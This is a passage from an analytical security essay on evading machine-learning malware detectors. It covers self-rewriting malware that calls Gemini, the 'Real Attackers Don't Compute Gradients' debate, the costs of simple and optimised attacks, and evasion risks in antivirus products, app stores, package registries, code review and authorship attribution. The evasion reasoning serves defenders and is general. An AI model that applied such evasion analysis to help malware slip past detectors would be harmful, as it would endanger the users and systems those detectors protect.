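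The filler resembles the benign code in the transplantation attack, but nobody chose it by measuring its effect on a detector. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't compare detection with and without the filler, so CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM are evidence that attackers use it but don't establish whether it helps malware evade detection.

PROMPTFLUX also rewrites without feedback from a detector. Any rewrite changes the file's fingerprint and may stop a signature from matching. A learned detector is harder to evade this way, since Lucas and colleagues found that randomly rewritten malware almost never evaded their detectors. A language model's rewrites aren't random and may target code that looks suspicious, but here they aren't guided by whether the last version evaded detection.

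Repeated rewriting also risks breaking the malware. Suppose each rewrite preserves the program's function with probability 0.98, and each version is built from the one before. After a day of hourly rewrites, the chance that the program still works is

$$0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$$

and after a week it is about 3%. The malware could test each version before replacing itself, but it would then need to carry the tests. It also has to contact a model and carry the key to an account, which gives defenders something to look for and the provider something to shut off. Google is well placed to notice malware that calls Gemini, so its reports may miss malware that uses a model on the attacker's own servers.

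### Do real attackers need optimised attacks?

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argue that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, which are easier than searching for edits that fool a model. They say security teams have therefore given defences against optimised attacks low priority. One of their examples is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Attackers evaded it with changes such as altering the company's logo, which require no knowledge of the model's weights.

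Surveys of practitioners support this conclusion. Kumar and others interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models from attack or to respond to one. This suggests that defence was a low priority, but that could be because the threat is small or because organisations have neglected it.

The newer cases add to the sceptics' evidence. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) attributes the malicious releases to stolen credentials. These let the attackers publish under the names of trusted projects, which helps an attacker more than a slightly lower malware score. SecurityWeek reports that some packages in the same wave no longer contained the malicious payload and instead searched the computer for a separately installed copy.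 A scanner that reads one package at a time can't find the payload in those packages, however robust its model is.

Even so, attackers' choices reveal only which method is cheapest. If $c_s$ is the cost of a simple evasion, $c_o$ the cost of an optimised one and $c_b$ the cost of avoiding the detector altogether, a sensible attacker pays

$$\min(c_s,\ c_o,\ c_b)$$

If we see only simple evasions, we can infer that $c_s$ is usually the smallest, but not that $c_o$ is high. Nor can we infer that the model is safe, since a low $c_s$ means it is already failing. If defenders remove the simple evasions, the optimised ones may become the easiest.

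Which method is faster also depends on how many evasive programs the attacker needs. Suppose a manual edit takes an hour and works one time in five, so each evasive program takes five hours on average. An optimised attack takes 40 hours to set up, then one minute per attempt, and works nine times in ten. The manual method is faster for up to eight programs, but for 100 programs it takes 500 hours, while the optimised attack takes about 42. A simple method that works on nearly every file, like the one against Cylance, is faster than either, so defenders have good reason to look for such weaknesses first.

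Incident reports describe the final file, which rarely reveals how the attacker chose the edits. Someone could pick the benign strings to append by intuition, by trial and error, or with a gradient, and the resulting files might look the same. The claim in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, that real attackers don't compute gradients, is a reasonable inference from attackers' incentives and the available cases, but it is hard to confirm from captured malware.

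Both sides can agree that defenders should test simple edits before elaborate ones and include attempts to bypass the model. They can also agree that researchers should compare an optimised attack with the simplest method that might achieve the same result, as Ling and colleagues did when they ran ordinary obfuscators alongside MalGuise. The obfuscators rarely worked, so simple methods are not always as effective as optimised ones.

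### Where the threat is most concrete

The balance between simple and optimised attacks depends on the setting. An attacker who can score files privately has little reason to stop at the first failure, while one who risks exposure with every attempt has to be more careful. The settings differ roughly as follows:

| Setting | What the attacker can query | What the edit must preserve | Who else checks | What one miss can cost |
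|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus on a computer | an installed copy, often without limit | the malicious function | behaviour monitoring, email and network filters | one computer, possibly then a whole network |
| App store | the store's decision, at the risk of losing the account | the malicious function and an app that people want to keep | human reviewers, a scanner on the phone | every phone that installs the app before its removal |
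| Package registry | public scanners, and whether a release stays available | installation and the theft, often the package's normal use too | security companies, the project's own developers | keys and passwords, and software built with the package |
| Code review | the same model, if it is public | the flaw, and code that compiles and passes the project's tests | other developers, conventional analysis tools | a flaw in every copy until someone fixes it |
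| Authorship attribution | often only a substitute | the program's function | investigators with other evidence | a false accusation or an unidentified author |

Antivirus products are the most concrete case. The Cylance researchers had the model itself, so the usual objection that white-box attacks assume too much does not apply. An attacker learns less from a product that keeps its model on a server, but can still install a copy and see what it blocks. Suppose each variant of some malware has a 5% chance of getting past the product. If the variants succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the attacker tests them on a disconnected machine, the vendor may never see the failures. The CERT Coordination Center advises customers to add other layers, such as a scanner on the email server, because malware that evades one model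 may not evade the rest.

**App stores** make it harder for attackers to test malware against the detector. A developer who submits 20 malicious variants gives the store 20 samples and may lose the account after the first. The model also stays on the store's servers, so the attacker learns little more than whether each app was accepted. Attackers can avoid the store by persuading people to install an app from elsewhere, which leaves only the phone's own scanner to block it. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to operate the phone's screen, shows why both checks matter. In May 2026, Google reported finding no apps containing it in its store and said that the scanner on Android phones blocks known versions. Google owns the store, so this evidence is not independent, and it doesn't show whether the scanner blocks versions that Google doesn't recognise.

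**Package registries** let almost anyone publish, and installing a package can run its code immediately, so an attacker needs to succeed only briefly. The Hades attackers published six malicious PyPI releases in under a minute, and Endor Labs says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes. One warning sign was the use of a JavaScript tool to upload Python packages, which no edit to the code would have hidden. The fake npm plugin stayed available for nearly two years after a database had listed it. For registries, the time between detection and removal can therefore matter more than the detector's accuracy. The scale also favours automated analysis, since SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious files in the affected packages across the two registries.

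In **code review**, the evidence of successful evasion still comes from laboratories. An attacker can test malicious changes privately if the project uses a public model, and a hidden flaw in widely used software could be worth a great deal of effort. But the project's other developers also have to approve the change. If they begin to accept code solely because the model flags nothing, that protection disappears and the laboratory success rates become more relevant. Attackers who already control a trusted developer's account may not need to evade the model.

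**Authorship attribution** has the least evidence of real attacks, but its errors can cause an unusual kind of harm. A false attribution may send investigators after an innocent person, whereas another scanner can often find a missed malicious file later. Attackers can rarely query the investigators' model, so the lower success rate that Quiring and colleagues measured with only a substitute model is more relevant. Unlike the contest entries in that test, real malware contains copied code and the work of several people, who may not be among the candidates. Investigators would therefore have reason to distrust the model even if nobody had tried to deceive it.
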